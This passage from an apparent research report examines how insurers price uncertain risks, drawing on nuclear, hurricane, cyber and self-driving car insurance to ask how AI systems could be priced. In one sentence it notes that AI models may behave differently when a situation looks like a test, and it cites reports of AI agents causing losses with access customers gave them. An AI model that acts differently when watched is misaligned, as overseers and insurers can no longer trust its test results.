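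The 1-in-400 figure may not be what underwriters believed either, because premiums also cover expenses, profit and uncertainty. For example, dividing the retailer's $70,000 premium by the $20,000 cost of a claim gives 3.5 claims a year, although its underwriter expected two. But loadings of that size don't explain a factor of 50, so insurers evidently didn't base their prices on the official calculation.

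Nuclear insurers used inspections to distinguish between reactors. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, has covered most of the US nuclear industry for nearly seven decades, according to an ANI staff member in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026). ANI's inspectors visit each insured site, and their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the safety regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, so ANI, the regulator and the industry seem to agree about which plants are run badly. But there have been too few accidents to check whether a plant with a 20% surcharge has a 20% higher risk.

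ANI could accept an uncertain rate partly because its losses are capped. After inflation, its maximum cover has barely grown since 1957. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that after a bad enough accident, the operators of all the reactors in the scheme must contribute up to $158 million each, about $15 billion in total. If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more. Insurers have profited from this business, but that doesn't show they estimated the chance of a catastrophe correctly, since most of its cost would fall on others.

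### Which of these conditions do AI tests meet?

Hurricane modelers can check each part of a model against separate data, such as weather records of storms, measured windspeeds, and surveys of damaged buildings. Florida has a standard on the independence of a model's components, which should make it harder for errors in different parts to cancel out unnoticed. AI testers have some comparable data. The retailer's chat logs show how often customers dispute a voucher, and its system logs show how often the order database times out. But testers have no equivalent of the damage surveys for the step from a failure to a paid claim. They also can't look up how often a language model mishandles a refund, as an engineer can look up a pump's failure rate, because a model that behaves well in one company's software may not do so in another's.

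The hazard and the buildings also change slowly enough for a review to remain useful. Model vendors' alternative storm rates for the next few years, which account for busier and quieter periods in the Atlantic, raise TWIA's average annual loss by 6% to 10%. Florida revises its standards every two years, and the commission will vote on models under its November 2025 standards 18 to 20 months later, between May and July 2027. If the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four months, as in the estimates mentioned earlier, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time. A regulator that approved individual test results would always be approving results for obsolete systems. It could instead approve a test procedure and require testers to rerun it on every new version, much as insurers run an accepted hurricane model on each year's houses. The procedure would also need frequent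 revision as agents take on new kinds of work.

Outside review is the easiest condition to copy for AI systems. Experts could inspect a developer's tests on site, keep its trade secrets confidential and publish a verdict, as Florida's experts do for catastrophe models. They could judge whether the test cases match real use and whether the tester counted failures properly. They couldn't yet ask the developer to reproduce known insurance losses, because there are so few involving AI.

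Unlike hurricanes, attackers can seek out weak targets. An attacker who fails to trick one company's agent can try another, or look for a method that the tests left out. Customers can tune their systems to a test that sets their premium, and models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The comparison with storms works better for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a refund policy, because no one is trying to cause them. It is weakest for deliberate attacks, which the builders of cyber catastrophe models also have to estimate.

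## What does cyber insurance show about pricing a risk that keeps changing?

Cyber insurance covers a firm's losses from hacking, malicious software and computer failures. Attackers change their methods once their targets learn to defend themselves, so claims from a few years ago can predict next year's poorly. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the market into an experimental stage, a data breach stage and a ransomware stage. In the data breach stage, lawsuits over stolen personal records were often the largest cost. In the ransomware stage, criminals locked firms' computers and demanded money, and lost business became a major cost.

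### Borrowed and guessed prices

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings that insurers made to regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it had set its prices. Insurers used outside data, copied competitors, adapted prices from other kinds of insurance, relied on their underwriters' experience, or apparently guessed. Some combined several of these methods, and the study doesn't count how many used each.

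One insurer said it had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of claims against people who manage employee benefit plans to project the growth of cyber losses, because the policies covering those claims had similar limits. Insurance professionals told the researchers that copying competitors is common and appropriate. Copying keeps a newcomer's prices in line with the market, but agreement among insurers that copied the same guess isn't evidence that the guess was right.

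The filings included 69 different rate schedules, the tables and formulas that produce a premium. Nineteen charged flat rates, four of them with a basic adjustment for hazard. In a slide presentation of the study, Romanosky and colleagues show one such calculation for small businesses, covering computer attacks:

expected loss = 0.20% × $49,800 = $99.60

premium = $99.60 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $153

This has the same structure as the retailer's premium, with a single 35% loading. The other 50 schedules multiplied a base rate by a series of factors, which in 39 schedules included answers to security questions. In one example from the slides, a firm with assets of up to $100 million starts at $5,000, and a factor of 1.20 for health care raises this to $6,000. In another example, the insurer asks whether the firm has a written security policy and whether it reviews the policy every year. If the same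 firm answered yes to both questions, its premium would fall from $6,000 to between $4,800 and $5,400. If it answered no to both, the premium would rise to between $6,600 and $7,200.

The questions mostly checked whether such a policy existed, and rarely what it contained. They also focused on how many records a firm held and how sensitive they were, and covered little about its computer systems. That made sense for data breaches, but ransomware can shut down a factory that holds hardly any personal data, and the loss then depends on how quickly the factory can restore its systems.

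### Loss ratios before and after the ransomware surge

American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, according to Trout, who considers 40% to 60% a typical target and anything lower a possible sign of overpricing. So the early prices weren't especially accurate, but they left enough room for error that claims could double relative to premiums and still take only about 65 cents of each premium dollar.

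Claims then did roughly that. Ayers reports figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state regulators, which put the average loss ratio of the 20 largest cyber insurers at 44.6% in 2019 and 66.9% in 2020. Insurers raised their rates by 15% to 50% from late 2020. The broker Aon calculated a ratio of 66% for 2021, according to *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022). The premiums and policy counts in NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) show how sharply prices changed:

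| Year | Loss ratio | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | $680 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $690 |
| 2021 | 66% | $1,290 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $1,620 |

The averages combine cheap add-ons with large corporate policies, so a change in the mix of policies sold would also change them. Still, the average premium nearly doubled in 2021 while the loss ratio hardly changed. Claims were becoming more expensive, and a price increase takes time to affect the loss ratio because customers pay the old price until they renew. If renewals are spread evenly through the year, only about half the premium earned in the first year of an increase is at the new price.

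Annual loss ratios can also hide a pricing mistake until it's too late to correct. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* groups claims at Lloyd's by the year the policy began, and projects a loss ratio of 37% for policies from 2015 but 129% for those from 2019. A policy sold in October 2019 ran until October 2020, well into the surge. The 2019 ratio for the United States, a different market, gave little warning of losses on this scale.

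Trout attributes the surge mainly to the pandemic, when firms moved to remote work faster than they could secure it, and considers the surge a failure to price pandemics rather than cyber risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, date the surge to 2019 and 2020 and think it showed how little insurers knew about ransomware. The loss ratio had already risen by 12 points between 2017 and 2019, so the pandemic can't fully explain the surge. Even if the pandemic set off most of the attacks, insurers had still charged too little to cover them.

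The market may be repeating part of this cycle. The rating agency AM Best put the US loss ratio for 2025 at 53%, the first above 50% since the surge. Prices fell for an eighth consecutive quarter in early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). An AM Best analyst quoted in Reinsurance News said that insurers raised prices immediately last time, but price cuts are now speeding up. Cyber insurance is still profitable worldwide, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

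AI agents are changing cyber risk again, because they can cause a loss while using access that the customer deliberately gave them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers rewriting their policies for these agents.

### From questionnaires to scans

A questionnaire can mislead an insurer even when the customer doesn't lie. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a firm that requires a second proof of identity at login but forgets to switch this on for some older accounts. The firm can truthfully say that it uses the control, but attackers can still get in through the accounts it missed.

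Over the past decade, insurers have added outside-in scans, which take minutes and examine whatever a firm exposes to the internet, such as login pages and outdated server software. A scan can't show whether the firm has ever tested its backups. Trout and colleagues describe how some insurers now also obtain data on customers' security settings from cloud providers, keep scanning after the sale and warn customers about new weaknesses. For pricing, a scan has much the same role as a performance evaluation of an AI system. It finds weaknesses in the customer's current system but doesn't measure how often they lead to claims.

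There is little public evidence that scan scores or particular controls predict claims. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, described empirically backed controls as "few and far between" in a public comment. The closest the report by Trout and colleagues comes to an effect size is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses grew over four years by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. If both groups started at the same level, insured firms ended with about half the losses. But careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance, and the survey can't separate the effect of scans from that of any other requirement.

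Sorting incidents by type hasn't helped much with forecasting either. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* reports a comparison of widely used classifications of cyber events. Almost all of them had years in which they produced forecasts no better than those made with random categories or no categories.

Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security, but they would need data on many customers to justify one. In 2024, American insurers received nearly 50,000 claims on 4.37 million policies, or about 1.1 per hundred. Suppose customers with good scan scores make 25% fewer claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, an insurer would have to follow about 19,000 customers with good scores and 19,000 without for a year. The NAIC also reports that only about a quarter of closed claims ended in a payment.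 If the insurer counted only paid claims, it would need more than 70,000 customers in each group.

Large insurers could collect that much data, especially by pooling it, and several major ones formed a partnership to do this in 2021. But Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers may avoid gathering detailed incident reports because people suing their customers might obtain the reports. Attackers may also have changed their methods by the time the results arrive. An AI insurer with a few hundred customers could not check its test scores this way.

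### How cyber catastrophe models work

A cyber catastrophe model maps the technology that insured firms share, rather than the locations of houses. The modeler records which cloud providers and software each firm uses, then simulates events such as an outage, a faulty update or malicious software that spreads by itself. For each event, the model estimates how many firms it disrupts and for how long, then applies the terms of their policies.

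Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, 3,000 of which rely on the same cloud provider. An outage costs each of them $10,000 an hour, and their policies pay only for losses after the first ten hours:

12-hour outage: 3,000 × 2 hours × $10,000 = $60 million

24-hour outage: 3,000 × 14 hours × $10,000 = $420 million

An outage that lasts twice as long costs the insurer seven times as much, so a modest error in the simulated duration can cause a large error in the estimated loss. The insurer also needs the annual rate of such outages. Hurricane modelers can fit their rates to a century or more of weather records, but today's large cloud providers have existed for only about 20 years.

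Trout collects seven published estimates of a cyber catastrophe, ranging from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion. Most of the spread arises because the figures measure different things. The highest counts economic losses over five years, including slower growth, while the lowest counts only insured losses. Two estimates of insured US losses are much closer, at $23.8 billion (2019) and $30 billion (2023). But the first describes selected scenarios and the second is a loss with a 1-in-250 chance in any year, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Trout thinks all seven might agree to within a factor of ten if they measured the same thing. That range would still be much wider than the 44% gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the Texas windstorm insurer's 1-in-100 loss. None of the seven figures comes from running several vendors' models on a single portfolio, so they don't show how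 much the vendors disagree.

### CrowdStrike

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Within a week, the modeling company CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Although the modelers already knew what had failed and how long the main disruption had lasted, their high estimate was almost four times the low one.

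It is hard to tell from insurers' annual results which end of the range was closer. Global cyber premiums were nearly $15 billion in 2024. The low estimate is under 3% of that and the high one is 10%, so ordinary yearly variation in claims could hide a loss of either size. Many claims from such an event also take a long time to settle, particularly if customers and suppliers sue each other.

Trout counts the CrowdStrike outage among the incidents that insurers had successfully priced in, because early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums afterward. But even the high estimate of insured losses is only a twentieth of the $30 billion in the 1-in-250 scenario. The outage may show that insurers can absorb a moderate shared failure, but it hardly tests whether they have the right probability for a severe one. Trout and colleagues also put total American losses from the outage in the tens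 of billions of dollars, so most of the losses must have been uninsured.

### Catastrophe bonds

Many cyber insurers pass much of their risk to reinsurers. According to the NAIC, they ceded roughly 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums in 2022. Some also transfer part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The first dedicated cyber bond appeared in 2023, and several more followed in 2024.

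Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the full amount at the start, and it stays in a safe account. They earn interest on it plus a payment from the insurer, called the spread. If a defined catastrophe happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money. The trigger can be the insurer's own losses, the whole industry's losses, or a measurable event such as a cloud outage of a certain length.

Suppose a $100 million bond has a modeled 1.5% chance each year of losing investors everything, so the expected loss is $1.5 million a year. If the spread is 9%, investors receive $9 million a year, or six times the modeled expected loss. They would break even on average if the real chance of a payout were 9% a year, ignoring the spread they would miss after a payout.

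A high multiple therefore lets investors use a probability they don't fully trust. As with nuclear premiums, it doesn't show which probability they think is right, because they also want to be paid for tying up their money and for the chance of losing all of it at once.

An insurer could price cover for a shared AI model in the same way, by using a simulated failure probability to estimate the expected loss and charging a large multiple of it. But customers might not buy cover priced at six times the expected loss.

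### Two readings of the record

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers never learned to price policies according to each firm's security. They say most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a customer has little reason to expect better security to lower its premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI insurance. They think the technology changes too fast for insurers to benefit much from accidental AI failures being, in theory, potentially easier to predict than deliberate attacks.

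The rate filings support this only in part. On paper, well over half of the schedules adjusted for security answers. But in the examples from the slides, the base rate is nine times as high for the largest firms as for the smallest, while the written-policy questions change the price by a factor of 1.5 at most. The filings also leave out the surplus lines market and can't show how underwriters used the discretion that the schedules gave them. Pain and Romanosky (2026) wrote *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* for an insurance industry body and still found that insurers struggle to tell customers apart by risk, which suggests that the problem has outlasted the questionnaires.

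Trout points to the industry's total results instead. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3.1 billion in insured losses, and the loss ratio stayed at 32.4%. But that ratio can't have included most of those losses. American cyber insurers collected $4.1 billion in premiums in 2020 and less in earlier years, so a 32.4% loss ratio in 2017 represents at most about $1.3 billion. The rest must have fallen on other kinds of policy, on insurers outside the United States, or in later years. The drug maker Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies. The low cyber loss ratio in 2017 is therefore weak evidence that insurers had priced such attacks correctly. Trout also acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep the business profitable, and that total results show little about how insurers price individual customers.

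The two readings are compatible because Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing may be enough to keep insurers solvent. If every firm pays the average price for its size and industry, total premiums can cover total claims even though careful firms subsidize careless ones.

Trout and colleagues offer evidence that some insurers do better than this. Among the 20 largest cyber insurers, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% over several years. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they attribute partly to better selection of customers and help with security.

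Some of that gap would exist even if all insurers were equally good. The best and worst quarters of insurers seem to be chosen by each year's results, so luck helps decide which group an insurer falls into. If 20 identical insurers had results that followed a bell curve, the averages of the best five and worst five would typically differ by about 2.4 standard deviations. Luck alone would therefore produce the whole 2019 gap if it gave each insurer's loss ratio a standard deviation of 22 points. A standard deviation of 30 points would produce the 2020 gap, and luck probably does matter more when large claims surge.

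Skill would be a more convincing explanation if the same insurers did well year after year. Trout and colleagues name Beazley and Corvus, now part of Travelers, as leading specialists with low loss ratios. In NAIC's 2024 figures, Beazley had the lowest ratio of the 20 groups, at 9%, while Travelers, at 54%, was slightly above the market. Both figures are imperfect tests, because Travelers sells a lot of cyber cover that didn't come from Corvus, and Beazley's figure excludes business it wrote through an offshore company. An insurer can also get a low loss ratio by charging more. If two insurers have identical claims and one charges 50% more, its loss ratio is a third lower.

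A better test of firm-specific pricing would compare customers of the same insurer. If an insurer charges some firms twice as much as others of the same size and industry because of their scan scores, those firms should also cost it about twice as much in claims, on average. Cyber insurers have the records to check this. AI insurers could prepare for the same check by keeping test scores for every customer, including those who never make a claim, from the day they sell their first policy.

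## What evidence has been used to price insurance for self-driving vehicles?

Self-driving cars have well-developed simulators and a growing record of real crashes and claims. The cars also log every mile, so insurers can easily measure exposure. If anyone has used simulation to price insurance for an AI system and later found out whether the price was right, it was probably for self-driving cars.

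### How many miles would be enough?

Self-driving cars had almost no driving record in 2015. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on United States roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, using the 3/n bound, that their rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

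Those 275 million miles assume a perfect record. Measuring the rate, or proving a modest improvement, takes much longer:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no worse than humans', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
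| Detect a rate 20% below humans' (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. This made simulation attractive, because a developer can simulate miles on many computers at once and repeat them after every software update. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation along with several other methods, but warned that uncertainty would remain. They also suggested pilot projects in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability.

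An insurer has an easier problem than a regulator concerned mainly with deaths, because most claims are for damaged cars and minor injuries, which happen often enough for the insurer to estimate their rate. Deaths still affect the price because a single fatal claim can cost as much as hundreds of claims for minor damage.

### Claims from 25 million driverless miles

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service without human drivers. It worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against ordinary drivers. A liability claim is made by someone who says that the driver or company owes them money.

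The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo reported 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers in the same areas. It reported no injury claims, compared with a human rate of 1.11 per million miles. With no injury claims over that distance, the injury claim rate is below 3 ÷ 3.8, or 0.79 per million miles, with 95% confidence. This is lower than the human rate, but the distance is far too short to show anything about deaths.

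Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26. The reductions were almost as large against recent car models with features such as automatic emergency braking.

Two claims are very few to set a price from. Suppose μ is the number of injury claims Waymo should expect over that distance. A 95% interval runs from the value of μ at which two or more claims would be a 2.5% surprise to the value at which two or fewer would be:

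lower end: 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.24

upper end: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 7.2

Even the upper end of the interval, 7.2 injury claims, is 72% fewer than the 26 expected from human drivers, so Waymo's advantage is not in doubt. But the upper end is 30 times the lower end. If an injury claim cost $100,000 on average, a made-up figure, the expected injury cost per million miles would be $7,900, with an interval from about $1,000 to $29,000. The interval for property damage is proportionally narrower, at 4.1 to 17.1 claims, but a price could still be half what it should be.

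The interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of claims. Both injury claims were still open, so their cost was unknown. The miles were driven between 2018 and July 2024, according to NBC Bay Area, and Waymo changed its software many times in those years. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, who co-wrote both studies, told the broadcaster that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some claims for reasons other than responsibility.

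An insurer could reasonably use these studies to justify a large discount from the rates for human drivers. But the studies report insurance claims, and neither Waymo nor Swiss Re presented them as the basis for a particular premium.

### Crashes, claims and fault

Waymo has since driven ten times as far. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost the distance in the 2016 calculation, and compares its crashes with a human benchmark for the same areas:

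| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. If a driver runs into a Waymo car waiting at a red light, the crash is counted, but the other driver's insurer should pay for it. Waymo's insurer can also end up paying a passer-by for an injury that Waymo didn't cause, to avoid a lawsuit. A liability insurer therefore needs the number and cost of claims against Waymo, but an insurer covering repairs to Waymo's own cars would care about most of the crashes.

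*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines the crash reports that American operators must send to the federal road safety agency. From June 2025 to April 2026, Waymo reported 648 crashes in four cities over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. The 11 claims in the second Swiss Re study come to 0.43 per million miles. An insurer that mistook reported crashes for claims would charge about 13 times too much. Many of the reports concern very light contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

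An insurer also cannot assume that self-driving cars produce as many claims per crash as human drivers do. Dividing Waymo's injury crash rate by its injury claim rate gives about eight crashes per claim, compared with between three and four for human drivers. These ratios are rough because the crash and claim figures cover different years and cities, but the difference is what one would expect if Waymo's cars cause a smaller share of the crashes they are in than human drivers do. An insurer that applied the human ratio would therefore overestimate Waymo's claims, even if a simulator predicted its crashes perfectly.

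The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles.

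The injury result is very close to Waymo's own 82%. The San Francisco results differ more, with IIHS finding 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reporting 90% fewer injury crashes. Both may be correct, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. An underwriter choosing a discount for San Francisco would still have to decide which comparison best reflects the crashes that lead to insurance claims.

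Even the mileage can be uncertain. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and according to IIHS only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Jang estimated each city's miles by dividing Waymo's total according to the city's share of all miles up to December 2025. This gives Austin 7.3 million miles and the highest crash rate of the four cities, 10.2 per million miles. But Waymo's driving in Austin was growing quickly. The company's totals imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone, so the true rate was probably much lower.

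### Setting a rate for a new city

A fleet that moves to a new city has no local claims. For this case, Jang proposes using experience from cities where the cars already drive, rather than simulation. The method compares cities by their roads, population and past crashes among human drivers, then gives more weight to experience from cities similar to the new one. The estimate for Boston, for example, draws mostly on data from San Francisco.

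For a hypothetical launch in Boston, the model's median forecast is 1.2 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. Miami's interval is wider, from 0.05 to 11.3. Both intervals are too wide to be much use to an insurer quoting a price.

The medians also look too low. They range from 0.7 to 1.2 for Miami, Boston and Denver, while the lowest rate among the four existing cities is 2.9. This is probably because the forecasts leave out the effect of the software version involved in about 99% of the recorded crashes. In the fitted model, that version multiplies the crash rate by about six, so including its effect would bring Boston to around seven. Because nearly all the data come from one version, the model can't reliably separate the software's effect from the general level of risk.

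Using claims data instead of crash data would not solve this problem. Jang points out that every software release is a new risk, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. A simulator can at least run the old and new versions on the same roads to compare them before the new one has any claims. That comparison needs only relative failure rates, so it may be the most useful application of a simulator for the insurer of a fleet that already has a claims record.

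### Did Waymo's simulations predict its record?

Engineers have estimated the benefits of safety features from simulation for decades, including anti-lock brakes and lane-departure systems. The usual approach splits the crash rate in two:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

A conflict is a situation in which someone must brake or swerve to avoid a crash. Conflicts are fairly common, so road tests can measure how often they occur, and a simulator can replay each one to see how often it ends in a crash. If a car meets 50 conflicts per million miles and crashes in 2% of them, it has one crash per million miles. This is probably the most natural way to get an insurance rate from a driving simulator.

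In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used police records to reconstruct how vehicles had moved in 72 of the fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city in the area where Waymo's taxi service began. They then ran 91 simulations, replacing one human driver with Waymo's software in each.

In 52 of these, Waymo took the place of the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it took the place of the driver who had to react. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, three crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, ended much as they had in reality.

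Taking all 91 simulations together, Waymo avoided 92% of the crashes, or 97% if the less severe ones no longer count. Its later record of 95% fewer serious crashes falls neatly in between. The pattern fits as well. On Waymo's figures through June 2026, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but front-to-rear crashes are down only 48% and make up almost half of those that remain. (That category also includes any crashes in which Waymo hit the car ahead.)

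The agreement on the percentage is much weaker evidence than it looks. Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The simulated crashes were all fatal and came from one suburb, while the later figure includes serious injuries in five metropolitan areas. Waymo had also changed its software in the meantime.

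More importantly, the simulations began with crashes that human drivers had already had. The rate for a driverless fleet has another part:

driverless crash rate = human crash rate × share that still happen + rate of new kinds of crash

Scanlon and colleagues estimated only the share of reconstructed human crashes that would still happen with Waymo's system driving. A car that misreads a construction sign and stops in a live traffic lane might cause a crash that no human driver would have had, so no reconstruction of human crashes would include it. The researchers also ran each scenario once, without varying the uncertain details of the reconstruction, and wrote that their results shouldn't be taken as a comprehensive estimate of Waymo's effect on safety.

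Waymo's other early publications don't contain the missing forecast either. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. When an operator took control, engineers could simulate what the car would have done otherwise and count any simulated collision. The counts were large enough to detect moderate differences in minor crashes but not in severe ones. There were no severe crashes, but at Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix, human drivers would have averaged only about 0.6 severe crashes over the same distance, so they would have had none more than half the time.

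*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a test in which Waymo's software must handle simulated emergencies well compared with a model of a human driver whose eyes are on the road. Engineers can make the test harder by giving the simulated driver a faster reaction time. A pass supports a decision to put the cars on the road, but it can't be converted into a number of crashes per mile. Waymo has never proposed relying on such a result alone, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats the comparison with human drivers as one method among many.

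A fair test of simulation would need a forecast of crashes or claims per mile, for a particular software version in particular cities, published before the cars drove there. None of these works contains one. Waymo also launched its service because its own tests looked good, so even an accurate forecast from Waymo would be little help in estimating how often good simulation results turn out to be wrong. That estimate would require the same forecasts from companies whose cars did badly, and those companies don't publish their mileage.

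### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly online, cuts per-mile rates for Tesla owners by about 50% while the car's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is on. The car reports which miles those were. Lemonade launched the product in Arizona in January 2026 and announced an Oregon launch for February. The name "Full Self-Driving" is misleading, since the driver has to supervise the system and take over when necessary. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) calls it a driver-assistance system.

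The public evidence for the discount comes from Tesla, which sells FSD. Lemonade cites Tesla's figures of 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer on other roads. It reasons that FSD miles are twice as safe and so should cost half as much to insure. The figures come from real driving, so the discount is not based on simulation, but they raise some of the same problems because the conditions in which they were collected may differ from those in which customers drive.

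Road type matters most. If Tesla's figures are right and the average crash costs the same with or without FSD, the fair price of an FSD mile is 86% of the manual price on highways and 37% elsewhere. Lemonade advertises 50% of the manual price for both, which would be 58% of the fair price on highways and about a third too high on other roads. Commuters who use FSD only on the highway would pay too little for those miles, so they have the most reason to sign up. Lemonade receives detailed data from the cars, so it could charge by road type if this became a problem.

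The overall 52% could also be partly an effect of where people use the system. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways and three times on other roads, whether FSD is on or not. If 80% of FSD miles but only 40% of manual miles are on highways:

FSD: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 crashes per million miles

manual: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 crashes per million miles

FSD would appear 36% safer even though it made no difference. Tesla's separate figures for highways and other roads remove some of this effect. But "other roads" includes quiet suburbs and crowded downtowns, and drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain or at a difficult junction. The comparison also depends on whether a crash counts against FSD or the driver when the driver takes over a second before it.

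The crash rate with FSD also depends on the driver's attention. If FSD made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and an attentive driver caught 99 out of 100, there would be one crash per million miles. If the driver became less attentive and caught only 98, the crash rate would double without any change in the software. IIHS notes that supervising a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A discount that encourages people to use FSD for longer could worsen both problems, so the crash rate among early users may not hold for customers who turn it on to save money. Waymo's record can't be used to measure this effect, because its cars don't rely on a driver.

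Insurance Journal reported at the launch that Lemonade expects to cut rates further as Tesla updates the software. That would mean lowering the price before the new version has much of a claims record. Lemonade's own claims would support its pricing better than Tesla's percentages, provided it compared FSD and manual miles by the same drivers on similar roads. The human baseline in the first Swiss Re study was about 4.4 liability claims per million miles. If FSD halves that rate, Lemonade would need about 46 million FSD miles to collect 100 claims, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% with 95% confidence.

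Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* gives a loss ratio of 76% for all of Lemonade's car insurance in the third quarter of 2025. This was before the Tesla product existed, so the figure doesn't help assess that product's pricing.

### Selling simulated losses to insurers

The start-up Valgo wants to sell insurers the loss estimates that the Waymo studies don't provide. Its launch announcement, *Risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*, on the website of the investor Y Combinator, describes models of the routes, tasks and surroundings of self-driving trucks and robots. Valgo says it turns simulations of these into loss estimates that insurers can use to set prices.

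Two of the founders, introduced only as Sydney and Robert, wrote a textbook on validating safety-critical systems. They are apparently Sydney Katz and Robert Moss, who co-wrote two of the studies on estimating rare failures described earlier. Robert also spent seven years at a government-funded laboratory, on the team that designed and tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A third founder comes from the insurance industry. The company therefore has expertise in finding rare failures in few simulator runs, but this doesn't narrow the simulation gap.

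Vehicles suit this approach better than chatbots do. A driving simulator produces the speed and angle of each collision, from which engineers can estimate injuries and damage. Scanlon and colleagues made such estimates when judging whether a simulated crash was less severe. Insurers have no comparable way to estimate the cost of a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund.

As with the travel agency's chatbot, the insurer still needs to know what share of failures lead to a claim and how much each claim costs. Waymo's ratio of crashes to claims would be a poor guide for trucks, since loaded trucks on highways have different kinds of crashes from taxis in cities. Valgo or its customers would have to get these figures elsewhere, probably from claims against ordinary trucking companies.

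The announcement includes an invitation for insurers and robotics firms to get in touch, but doesn't name any insurer that uses Valgo's estimates. On its own, it shows that the product is for sale, but not whether anyone has used it to price a policy or how claims compared with the estimates.

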